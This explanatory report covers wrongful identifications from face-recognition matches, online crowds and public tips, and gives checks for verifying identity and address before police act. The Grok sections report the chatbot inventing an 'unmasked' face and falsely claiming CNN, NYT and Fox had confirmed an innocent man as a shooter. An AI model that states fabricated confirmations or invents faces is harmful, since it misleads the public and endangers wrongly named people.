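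On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The investigator, Scott O'Connell, called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He says O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

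In January an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. She had been working that night but was too busy to follow what the man said to the girl. Nobody showed photographs to the girl. The manager had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away.

O'Connell asked for licence plate camera records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was evidence against the match, though Dillon could have travelled in another car. According to the complaint, O'Connell left the plate records, the phone call and the "regular customer" remark out of his warrant application. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and Dillon spent a night in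 jail.

Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October after the arrested man's lawyer showed that he had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*. Police could have asked about this before the arrest. They could also have looked for the scar in the original video, or for better pictures of the suspect in footage of his earlier visits. The suspect seems to have ordered his food online, so McDonald's may have had his real name or payment details, which the complaint alleges police never asked for.

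Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, face-search results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers had to make their own identification. The policy didn't explain what that required, so an officer could read it as permission to run a lineup. The police department responded to criticism by saying that prosecutors decide whether a warrant goes ahead. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause.

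### Angela Lipps

In July 2025 armed officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Police in West Fargo had a licence for Clearview's face-matching software, and the neighbouring city of Fargo used the result. Lipps is suing Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck sought a warrant with nothing to corroborate the match, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

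Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota and did not look like the woman in the surveillance video. No witness from the banks had named her. She also had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and an investigator could have found it before the arrest by asking her or checking her records. She spent about six months in jail, by her account without her medication or dentures, and lost her home, car and belongings.

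In both Lipps's and Dillon's cases, one agency ran the search and another sought the warrant. A warning about a blurred picture or a close second candidate can easily fail to reach the agency seeking the warrant. West Fargo and the state had policies against relying only on a face match, but Lipps's complaint alleges that Heck relied only on the match.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio

Osorio's case shows that a clear picture isn't enough either. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence. The teller thought the licence was fake and refused. Security cameras recorded an unobstructed view of his face.

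Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face-search software. It returned a booking photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name, which Kilmer concluded, for reasons that remain unclear, was Osorio's. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the images in the court file had little in common except that both men were black and had facial hair. Kilmer swore that he had found the booking photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video, but didn't mention the face search.

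Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he showed that he was at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man was at the bank. A call to his employer could have cleared him before anyone asked for a warrant.

Osorio sued, and on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that no earlier case clearly prohibited what he did, but Meredith answered that any reasonable officer would have known it was prohibited. He compared trusting the software without question to asking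 a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, which passers-by had robbed a bank.

The ruling is important but narrow, because Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. Meredith also relied on the claim that Kilmer had hidden the source of the match from the court that issued the warrant.

The ruling also doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed a similar lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had picked her from a lineup after a face search. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable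 cause. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief in the case that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. Until courts accept that argument more widely, police may be able to satisfy the Kentucky ruling by adding a lineup.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

As of July 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after false face matches. Reason reported that the arrests date from 2019 onwards. According to the complaint, police used photo lineups in more than half of the 15 cases, but Osorio is not among the people it names.

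The real number is almost certainly higher, because police often don't disclose the search, and defendants who don't know about it can't blame it for their arrest. A Louisiana detective who used Clearview to identify Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man, told the judge only that he had "a credible source". The same office had obtained warrants against two other people over the same theft, again citing a credible source, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The office later withdrew all the warrants. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that police reports may never mention AI tools that produced a lead.

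Cases can also take years to become known. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

New Jersey's highest court has ordered prosecutors in the Miles case to disclose the software's name and maker, its published error rates and the original probe image. This will help people who are charged, but people whom police question and release may never learn why the police came to them.

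The total also depends on what counts as a false match. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (The Florida Trib, September 2026) reported that Jacksonville deputies had arrested a supermarket manager, Nick, for soliciting a child online. Someone had taken Nick's photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. The software correctly matched the photographs to Nick, but he hadn't sent the messages. Even a perfect face search would have identified him, while tracing the account that sent the photographs could have led police to the impersonator.

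Nobody has published how many searches police run, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers use face matching on people standing in front of them. Mobile Fortify, the app whose results ICE calls "definitive", compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Customs and Border Protection runs the system, and both agencies have used the app since May 2025, according to Hendrix.

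An officer with a phone can take a much better picture than a ceiling camera, and can compare the result with the person's documents on the spot. This should make the app more reliable than a search from surveillance footage. But the person may not be in the records, and the app can confuse people who look alike even when the picture is good. Scanning someone again doesn't necessarily correct an error either, as in the case of the woman whom the app misidentified twice.

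ICE has not published test results that would support calling the app definitive. DHS says another of its image-recognition tools produces "possible matches" for analysts to review, which more accurately describes what face matching can do. Someone whose licence or passport contradicts the app's result may have no better evidence to offer.

### The case for face search as a source of leads

The man at the Kentucky bank had given a false name and apparently a fake licence. His face was one of the few clues he left, so searching for it was reasonable. A search that reduces millions of pictures to ten can help even if most of the ten are wrong, as long as officers check the candidates as they would names from an anonymous tip. They can often rule someone out with one call to an employer.

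Face searches can also help people who are wrongly accused. Clearview says a public defender used its software to find a key witness who helped clear someone of a vehicular homicide. At least 20 US jurisdictions have banned police from using face search. A ban would not end wrongful arrests, because witnesses make mistakes without software too, and it could leave police relying more on witnesses' memories.

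These are good reasons to run a search, but they don't justify arresting the person it finds. Dillon, Richardson and Osorio all had work records showing they were elsewhere, which police could have checked before arresting them. Detroit's rule keeps most of the benefit of searching. Officers can still use a match to decide whom to investigate, but they need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

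### Signs of a false face match

| Sign | What may have happened | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives a percentage but no candidate list | Other people scored almost as high | The full list, with scores and the cut-off |
| The probe is dark, angled or a photograph of a screen | The picture lost the details that separate two people | The original video file |
| The candidate lives far from the scene | A large gallery produced a look-alike | Work, phone and travel records for that day |
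| The only support is a lineup or an officer's comparison | The witness or officer picked the same look-alike | Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance |
| One person has a scar or tattoo that the other lacks | They are different people | Dated photographs and the original video |
| The probe came from an online profile or message | Someone used another person's photographs | Records of who controlled the account |
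| An identity document contradicts the match | The match is wrong, or the document is false | The issuing agency's record, then fingerprints |

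## Names put forward by online crowds and public tips

When police publish a picture of someone they can't identify, many people compare it with faces they know. Some send tips to the police. Others post a name online, and the person they name may get death threats before any officer has checked the claim.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264. Reddit users started a forum called findbostonbombers and searched photographs of the race for anyone suspicious. According to *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014), people began looking for spectators with backpacks after the FBI released images of the backpacks that had exploded.

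Amateur investigators circulated photographs of Salaheddin Barhoum, 16, and Yassine Zaimi, 24, who had stood near the finish line with bags on their shoulders. On Wednesday each went to a police station voluntarily. Officers interviewed both, told them they were not suspects and let them go, according to ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline*.

The New York Post still filled Thursday's front page with their picture, under the headline "Bag Men" and a line saying that federal agents were seeking them. The paper had obtained an FBI email sharing the picture with other officers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A closer look at the “Bag Men” defamation lawsuit*. The email asked who the two were, but local police already knew by the time the paper came out.

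A small box on the Post's cover said that no direct evidence linked the pair to the crime. The pair sued for defamation, and the judge held that a reasonable reader could take the cover to imply that they were the bombers, or that investigators thought so. The Post then settled on undisclosed terms. The disclaimer did little to help the Post, just as the words "potential match" later did little to help TransUnion.

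At 5.10pm on Thursday, 18 April, the FBI published photographs and video of two men it called Suspect 1 and Suspect 2. Officials said they released them partly to limit the damage amateur investigators were doing, according to Newser's *Reddit Apologizes For Boston Bomber 'Witch Hunt'*. *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* (Hern, 2013) points out that neither man had appeared in Reddit's searches. Everyone the forum had suspected up to then was therefore innocent.

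### Sunil Tripathi

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Rhode Island, had been missing since 16 March. His family had shared his photograph widely, hoping someone would see him.

By about 7.30pm on the Thursday, strangers were calling and emailing the missing student's family to accuse him of the Boston bombing, according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*. At 7.39pm a former classmate tweeted that he looked like Suspect 2. A Reddit user then asked in a new thread whether he was the second bomber. Another user replied "Leave the missing guy alone", according to Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'*. Around 10pm the family took down the Facebook page they had set up to find him, because it was filling with abuse, and contacted the FBI.

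The rumour was still fairly small between 8pm and 2am, when Twitter users linked Tripathi to the bombing one to three times a minute, mostly as speculation. Meanwhile, a shooting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had led to a manhunt and a gunfight in nearby Watertown. People listened to police scanners and posted what they thought they heard.

At 2.43am Greg Hughes, a Twitter user who had been following the rumour, wrongly tweeted that Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi, according to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. Nobody on the police radio had mentioned Tripathi. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer had spelled out a surname on the radio as "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a message unrelated to the bombing.

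At 2.50am another user, Kevin Michael, repeated the claim but credited it to the police "scanner", so it now seemed to come from a live police broadcast. Between 2.40am and 3am, the number of false tweets about Tripathi jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690.

Journalists helped to spread the missing student's name. The Dish (2013), a blog, collected tweets from that night, including one in which a BuzzFeed reporter marvelled that Reddit had been right about the student, "per the scanner". Nolan Hicks cautioned in reply that scanner reports are always unconfirmed, but he too assumed that the name had been on the scanner.

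Between 3am and 4am, Tripathi's sister Sangeeta missed 58 calls. A reporter from the news site Talking Points Memo left a voicemail saying the scanner had identified her brother as a potential suspect. Their mother kept wanting to answer the phone in case it was Sunil.

At about 6.40am the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tamerlan had died after the gunfight, and police arrested Dzhokhar that evening. Rappler reported that Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised on 22 April for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". Tripathi's body was found the next day. He had killed himself on 16 March, a month before the bombing.

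### How a crowd settles on the wrong person

When many people compare a photograph with every face they know, they find look-alikes, just as a search of a large gallery does. But in a crowd, someone who sees no resemblance usually posts nothing, so readers see only the apparent matches.

The case against Tripathi rested on a vague resemblance in poor photographs and one former schoolmate's remark, according to Firstpost's *Boston bombing*. A schoolmate knows the face better than a stranger does, but she was looking at the same grainy FBI picture as everyone else. Tripathi's disappearance removed the easiest way to clear him, since nobody could say where he had been on the day of the race. It added no evidence against him, though it may have seemed to.

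People then mistook repetition of the name for corroboration. The BuzzFeed reporter treated Reddit and the police scanner as two sources that agreed, but the scanner had never carried the name, and Hughes had been following the online rumour before he posted his claim. A journalist who saw the name on Reddit, Twitter and a news site that night was probably seeing the same rumour each time.

The objections did not spread with Tripathi's name. A retweet copies a claim without the replies beneath it, and Starbird and colleagues note that a message loses its link to its author, time and context as people pass it on. Marcus DiPaola, a photojournalist who was using Reddit's scanner transcripts to find his way around the manhunt, posted there that naming suspects was unethical, but people who saw Tripathi's name on Twitter would not have seen DiPaola's post.

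Twitter users eventually corrected the mistake. Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the rumour and 4,485 that corrected it, about five to one. Their collection had gaps, so the true numbers were higher. The ratio was much worse, 44 to one, for a false story about a girl who had died while running the marathon. Corrections had begun to overtake the Tripathi rumour even before the FBI named the brothers, but by then the family had already spent a night facing the accusation.

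### What an official appeal does differently

Public appeals can work very well. In June 2011 the FBI published photographs of Catherine Greig, the companion of the fugitive Boston gangster James "Whitey" Bulger. A reporter told PBS NewsHour that someone in Santa Monica, California, recognised her within about 36 hours, and that she and Bulger were in custody two days after the appeal.

In its Boston appeal, the FBI asked people to recognise two faces and to report names only to the FBI, through a confidential phone line. It told them to rely on no other pictures and not to approach anyone. An investigator who receives a wrong name this way can check it and discard it without the person knowing. Hern argues that a wanted poster works because many people see the picture, and that publishing the names they suggest adds almost nothing. The crowd has no way to check those names, and the people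 named can lose a great deal.

An online crowd can also help without naming anyone. On the night some Reddit users accused Tripathi, others found what seemed to be a clearer photograph of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev than those the FBI had released.

Official appeals also have drawbacks. The Tripathi theory began within hours of one, and police generally release suspects' photographs only as a last resort, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FBI releases new photos of 2 suspects in Boston bombing*. Murray Jennex, a crisis management expert, warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013) that useless tips can overwhelm investigators.

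### A right tip and a wrong name at Brown University

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and injured nine other people at Brown, Tripathi's old university. Over the next five days, social media users provided the lead that solved the case, but they also put forward the name of an innocent student.

The lead came from a man known only as John. He had run into the gunman several times before the attack and recognised him in the images police released, according to Fortune (2025). In a Reddit post quoted in the police affidavit, John wrote that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental (Connecticut Public, 2025). Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he did. The car led police to Claudio Neves Valente, a former student, whom they found dead on 18 December. He had evaded cameras and face recognition for days with a mask, a hard-to-trace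 phone and switched number plates, according to a second Fortune report (2025).

The innocent student was Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian. On 15 December, an anonymous X account posted his photograph beside police footage of the suspect. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) reports that other users claimed his walk matched the suspect's. Many users who noticed that pages about him had disappeared from the university's website took this as a sign of guilt or a cover-up. Brown said it had removed the pages for his safety because strangers were spreading his details. Kharbouch received constant death threats.

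John reported something he had seen himself, and police could trace a car without relying on anyone's opinion of a face. Kharbouch's accusers had only compared pictures of a masked man with pictures of a student. Police had also asked the public to go by gait, clothing and body type, as 10News reported on 16 December, because the mask left little else to identify the man by. It was reasonable to ask for private tips based on these traits, but they were a very poor basis for a public accusation because many people share a build and a way of walking.

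The accusation still reached the police. Kharbouch's lawyers said they had answered officers' questions about where he was on the day of the shooting, but an officer on the case told McCarthy (2025) for *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe* that Kharbouch had never been a person of interest. McCarthy also reports that after police detained and released another man, online users spread photographs of someone else with the same name.

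In every published account, it was people, not AI systems, who accused Kharbouch. AI comes into the case because officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of their images could lead to more misidentifications. Something similar happened in Minneapolis three weeks later.

### The invented face of an ICE officer

On 7 January 2026 an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, in her car. He wore a mask throughout the witnesses' videos. X users uploaded stills and asked Grok, an AI tool, to "unmask" him. Grok produced pictures of a bare-faced man in the same uniform, and Lead Stories (2026) confirmed that the pictures were AI-generated.

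Software cannot recover the part of a face hidden by a mask if the picture contains no information about it. An image generator adds a mouth and jaw that look natural beneath the visible eyes. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that such a picture can be clear but still "devoid of reality" when used to identify someone.

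That evening the name Steve Grove began to circulate with the image. One man of that name owned a gun shop in Missouri and said he had never been to Minnesota. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that angry messages flooded his Facebook page, and that Meta then removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. Another Steve Grove was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and Gizmodo suggested that the rumour may have started with his name. Its origin remains unclear, and Grok is known to have contributed only the face.

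Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner does resemble the man in the generated pictures. This resemblance could persuade people who had never seen the officer's face, even though the face in the pictures was invented. Police who ran such a picture through face-search software would get a list of people who look like the invented face.

News organisations identified the officer as Jonathan Ross without needing to see his face. Two senior officials had said that a car dragged the same officer the previous June, and the details matched a federal court filing that named Ross.

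### A chatbot as a false second source

Chatbots can also make a rumour look confirmed. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah. Users on X soon falsely named Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto, as the shooter, apparently because he resembled a man police had briefly detained. The claim seems to have started with an account called Fox 11 Reno, which was unconnected to the real television station, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025). Other users repeated the claim and cited "Fox".

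Some users asked Grok whether Mallinson was the suspect. Grok answered that he was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) found that none of the three had reported this. A user who had seen the original post and then checked with Grok would have seen four apparent sources for a claim that came from one fake account. Grok draws partly on posts from X, so it may have been repeating the rumour it was asked to check. In other replies it called the claim unconfirmed or discredited.

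CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect in the shooting of Charlie Kirk before officials named Tyler Robinson. Google's AI summary also wrongly described the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for. Newer models may handle breaking news better, but there may be no reliable reports to find in the first hours. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online, which makes these errors especially persuasive.

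The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, reposted a Grok "enhancement" of an FBI photograph and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect", according to PolitiFact. The office later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. Grok had distorted the suspect's features and clothing, so anyone who compared the image with an acquaintance could have reported the wrong man or failed to recognize the suspect.

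### How ICE's tip line uses a language model

ICE takes tips from the public by phone and online form. Analysts at its tip line search immigration and police databases for the people mentioned, then refer leads to other offices for investigation or enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. Officers can therefore receive a name that a neighbour only guessed.

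Since 2 May 2025, a language model has processed the web tips first. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's AI inventory, the model produces a short summary that analysts see before they read the details, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. Palantir supplies the system, which uses commercial models without extra training on ICE's data.

DHS rates this use as not high-impact. That rating is easier to defend here than for ELITE, because the model doesn't search for anyone and the analyst still has the original tip. But the category helps analysts find urgent tips sooner, so a false accusation that sounds urgent may be read before an accurate report of something minor. The summary also affects how an analyst reads the original tip, and an analyst in a hurry may read only the summary.

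Suppose someone sends in a tip saying that a friend showed them a social media post about a wanted man, and that he might be their new neighbour across the road, whom they have only seen from behind. A model could summarise this as "Tipster reports wanted man living across the road". An analyst reading only the summary would not know that the tipster was unsure, had never seen the neighbour's face and had got the idea from social media.

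Leaving the source of a name out of tip summaries matters most after an accusation has been widely shared. If 50 people report a name because they all saw the same post, summaries that omit the post make one repeated claim look like 50 separate sightings.

The model always summarizes tips in English, even when they are written in another language, and an analyst has to press a button to translate the full text. If the summary leaves out a phrase such as the Spanish *dicen que* ("people say"), someone who reads only the summary may not realize that the statement is hearsay. The inventory entry doesn't report how often summaries lose this kind of detail.

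In December 2025 ICE proposed adding fields to its tip form for a person's country of birth, immigration file number and criminal history, because it needed "more precise information". These would help to distinguish people with the same name, but they are for police officers who submit tips. Members of the public seldom know a neighbour's file number, so their tips will still often contain only a name and a description.

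### What to ask about a crowd-sourced name

1. **Who said it first?** Trace the reposts back to the earliest one. If it came from an anonymous account, or nobody can find it, there is no witness to question.
2. **What did that person see or know?** A car's colour and number plate can be checked. "He looks like the man in the photograph" is a comparison that any stranger could make.
3. **Did the tipster recognise the person before seeing the name online?** Someone who has already read the accusation may see a resemblance because they expect one.
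4. **Is the picture an original?** Compare it with the file that police or the witness released. If AI has sharpened, unmasked or completed the face, go back to the original.
5. **Where did each later source get the name?** Ask for the recording, article or document itself. A chatbot's statement that news organisations have confirmed it does not count as a confirmation.
6. **What have people said against it?** Read the replies to the first post and the full text of the tip, including anything the tipster was unsure about.

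## Verifying person and address before anyone acts

The same few checks catch most of the errors, whether officers got a name or address from a database, a language model, a face search or a stranger's tip. The order of the checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. For example, searching prison records with a namesake's birth date shows only whether the namesake is in prison.

### The order of checks

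1. Confirm who is sought. Take the full name, date of birth, photograph and file number from the original court, booking or immigration file. A list or summary may have lost something, as ICE's warrant for Peter Davis Brown lost his middle name.
2. Test the match on an identifier that played no part in making it. If software matched a name and birth date, compare fingerprints or a file number. ICE held Miguel Angel Ponce for hours in Houston and then admitted that it had confused him with a man of identical name and similar appearance, according to FOX 26's *Houston man mistakenly detained by ICE due to name confusion*. A general resemblance is a poor second identifier.
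3. Date the address, counting from the last good evidence that the target lived there.
4. Look for evidence that would rule the person out, such as a time card, a scar or another family's lease. Evidence of this kind existed in Robert Dillon's case, but the detective allegedly left it out of his warrant application.
5. Check custody and death records. This can come as soon as the name and birth date are certain. One of the men ICE wanted when its agents took ChongLy Scott Thao was already in prison, as Wight reported. A missing death record proves little, because the public version of the US Social Security death file has left out many deaths since 2011.
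6. Confirm identity again on contact, before an arrest if that is safe. Ask for a name and birth date without supplying them, since a frightened person may say yes to "Are you Peter Brown?" Then compare the answer, the person's documents and the person's face with the original file.

If a check fails, the requester should start again from the first one, because a birth date that doesn't match usually means the address belongs to somebody else too. Custody records and the warrant also need rechecking on the day of the visit, since the target can go to prison or a judge can cancel the warrant while officers are still planning.

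### When the data are right and the person is wrong

Officers can do the early checks well and still fail at the last one. In March 2026, ICE was looking for Deyvi Daniel Corona-Sanchez, a Mexican man, in South Burlington, Vermont. It had good evidence of his identity because fingerprints from a January arrest nearby matched those from his encounter with federal agents in Texas in 2022.

On 11 March an ICE agent, Colton Riley, was watching a house on Dorset Street. According to NEPM's *ICE chased wrong man on morning of Dorset Street raid, agency admits* (2026), Riley saw a Toyota Camry in the driveway and traced it to Corona-Sanchez through its registration. From about 50 yards away he watched two men get in. He estimated that the driver was 5 feet 7 inches tall and weighed 180 pounds, looked at a photograph of Corona-Sanchez and thought the two were the same man.

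According to ICE, a short chase followed, and the Camry hit two vehicles before the driver fled into the house. Agents obtained a search warrant and rammed the front door. Corona-Sanchez wasn't there. The agents detained three other immigrants who lived in the house, and judges later found those detentions unlawful.

Thirteen days after the raid, Riley wrote in a revised complaint that he no longer believed Corona-Sanchez had been in the car. One of the three residents, Christian Jerez Andrade, had told the FBI he was the driver. His lawyer says Jerez Andrade disputes ICE's account of the chase.

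Nothing published suggests that the fingerprints or the registration were wrong. Riley treated the car's owner as its driver, and his visual check could do little to correct that, because many men are about 5 feet 7 and 180 pounds and he already expected to see Corona-Sanchez when he looked at the photograph. His glimpse of the driver was enough to justify following the car, but it was then used in an application to search a home, without any better identification.

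Leo Garcia Venegas, a US citizen whom immigration officers have detained more than once, ran into the same assumption. He told ProPublica that officers blamed him for his latest arrest because he was driving his brother's car. DHS said that ICE had made a routine stop of a car registered to someone in the country illegally, and had released him after establishing who he was. DHS denied detaining him and described its operations as "highly targeted". Officers may well know whom they want, but they can't determine from a target list who is driving a car.

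Officers can also get the house wrong. In Portland, Oregon, federal agents broke into Gloria Magaña's home while looking for a man who did not live there. Her children told her that the agents were shouting for someone called Israel, a name nobody in the house used, according to CBS News' *ICE official defends agency's tactics amid fallout from raid on wrong home*. A household may lie to protect a relative, but a denial at the door is still a reason to check the lease or the names on the utility account before breaking in.

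### Why two sources may count as one

Suppose an address has an even chance of being the target's current home. A database would list it 80% of the time if the target lived there and 20% of the time if not, so a listing is four times as likely if the address is right. A listing therefore raises the odds that the address is right from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second listing, from an equally accurate database that got its information separately, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

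If the second database copied the first, it would have listed the same address whether or not the target lived there, so the chance that the address is correct stays at 80% no matter how many copies list it.

The requester usually doesn't know whether one source copied another. If there is a 50% chance that the second database copied the first, the two match 90% of the time when the address is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time when it is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). A match is therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the address is right as when it is wrong, and it raises the chance that the address is right from 80% to about 86%.

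Copied addresses are common because many products draw on a few suppliers. An address that a customer gave a bank can turn up in CLEAR, in ELITE, in a private investigator's database and on a website that an AI assistant reads. The requester might count these as four sources, even though they all trace back to the form the customer filled out at the bank. If an agency saves the address in its own files, the next agency to see it may take it for an official record.

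| Sources that seem to agree | What they may share | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial address searches | One credit bureau's headers | The owner's record of who rents the home |
| A broker's record and a chatbot's answer | A web page that copied the broker | A dated document from the target |
| ELITE and a contractor's database search | The same entry in CLEAR | A sighting by someone who has the target's photograph |
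| A face match and a witness's choice from a lineup | The same resemblance | Work or travel records for that day |
| Dozens of public tips | One popular post | A tipster who recognised the person before seeing it |

It helps to ask where and when each source got its entry. If two records contain the same mistake, such as a misspelled street or an impossible flat number, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

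Evidence against an address can be more useful than another database that supports it. Suppose the requester finds a lease in another family's name, which is ten times more likely if the target has moved out than if they still live there. The probability that the target lives at the address would fall from 94% to 62%, or from 80% to 29%.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 94% is good enough depends on what the requester plans to do. Let p be the chance that the person reached is the target, B the benefit of reaching the target and C the harm to a wrong person. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, the rule is to act only if

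p > C/(B + C)

| Harm to a wrong person, compared with the benefit of reaching the target | Chance needed before acting | Wrong people per 100 actions at exactly that chance |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 91 |
| Equal | 50% | 50 |
| 4 times | 80% | 20 |
| 10 times | 91% | 9 |
| 20 times | 95% | 5 |
| 100 times | 99% | 1 |

A neutral letter that reveals nothing about the case might belong in the top row, and an armed entry at dawn near the bottom. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which, read literally, corresponds to the 91% row.

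Even if the two databases from the earlier example are independent, they give 94.1%, just short of the 95% row's exact threshold of 95.2%. A third independent source of the same quality would raise this to 98.5%. If the second database had copied the first, the two would give only 80%.

Under the rule, every failed visit counts as harm to a stranger, but some failed visits end at an empty house. If w is the chance of meeting a wrong person, acting is worthwhile when p × B > w × C. With an 80% chance of reaching the target, a 10% chance of an empty house and a 10% chance of meeting a stranger, the harm must be less than eight times the benefit, instead of less than four times under the original rule.

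Further checks can also be worthwhile after p passes the threshold. Suppose C is five times B and p is 90%, which is above the required 83%. Acting at once is worth 0.4B on average (0.9B − 0.1 × 5B). A further check that catches nine in ten wrong people, and never rejects the target, raises that to 0.85B. The check is worth doing unless its drawbacks, including the risk that the target leaves in the meantime, outweigh the 0.45B gain, which is rarely the case for a phone call to a landlord or an employer.

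There are good objections to measuring these harms on one scale. The benefit goes to the agency, the creditor or the public, while the harm falls on a stranger who had no say, and the requester usually estimates both. Most mistaken visits end in a few minutes' embarrassment, but a few end in gunfire or months in jail, and an average hides those cases. People with common names face the risk repeatedly.

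The rule can also permit too much. If a target is so dangerous that B is four times C, the threshold drops to 20%, and officers could break into five homes to find one person. Few people would accept that, and the law doesn't allow it, because a judge deciding whether there is probable cause isn't supposed to weigh one household's rights against the average value of an arrest. So the formula works best as a minimum test, which can show that the evidence is too weak for a planned action but can't make an unlawful one acceptable.

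### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The evidence on having officers review AI output is mostly discouraging, though agencies often cite this review in response to concerns about AI. People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they could see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

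Experts are misled less often than novices by wrong AI suggestions, but still too often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones.

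Reviewing a list of faces is hard even without a recommended answer. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of similar faces that software had picked from passport photographs. Students got more than half of the lists of adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, but specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

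Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the software's errors as those errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. An officer checking addresses that are almost always correct is in much the same position as the people searching for the rarer tools.

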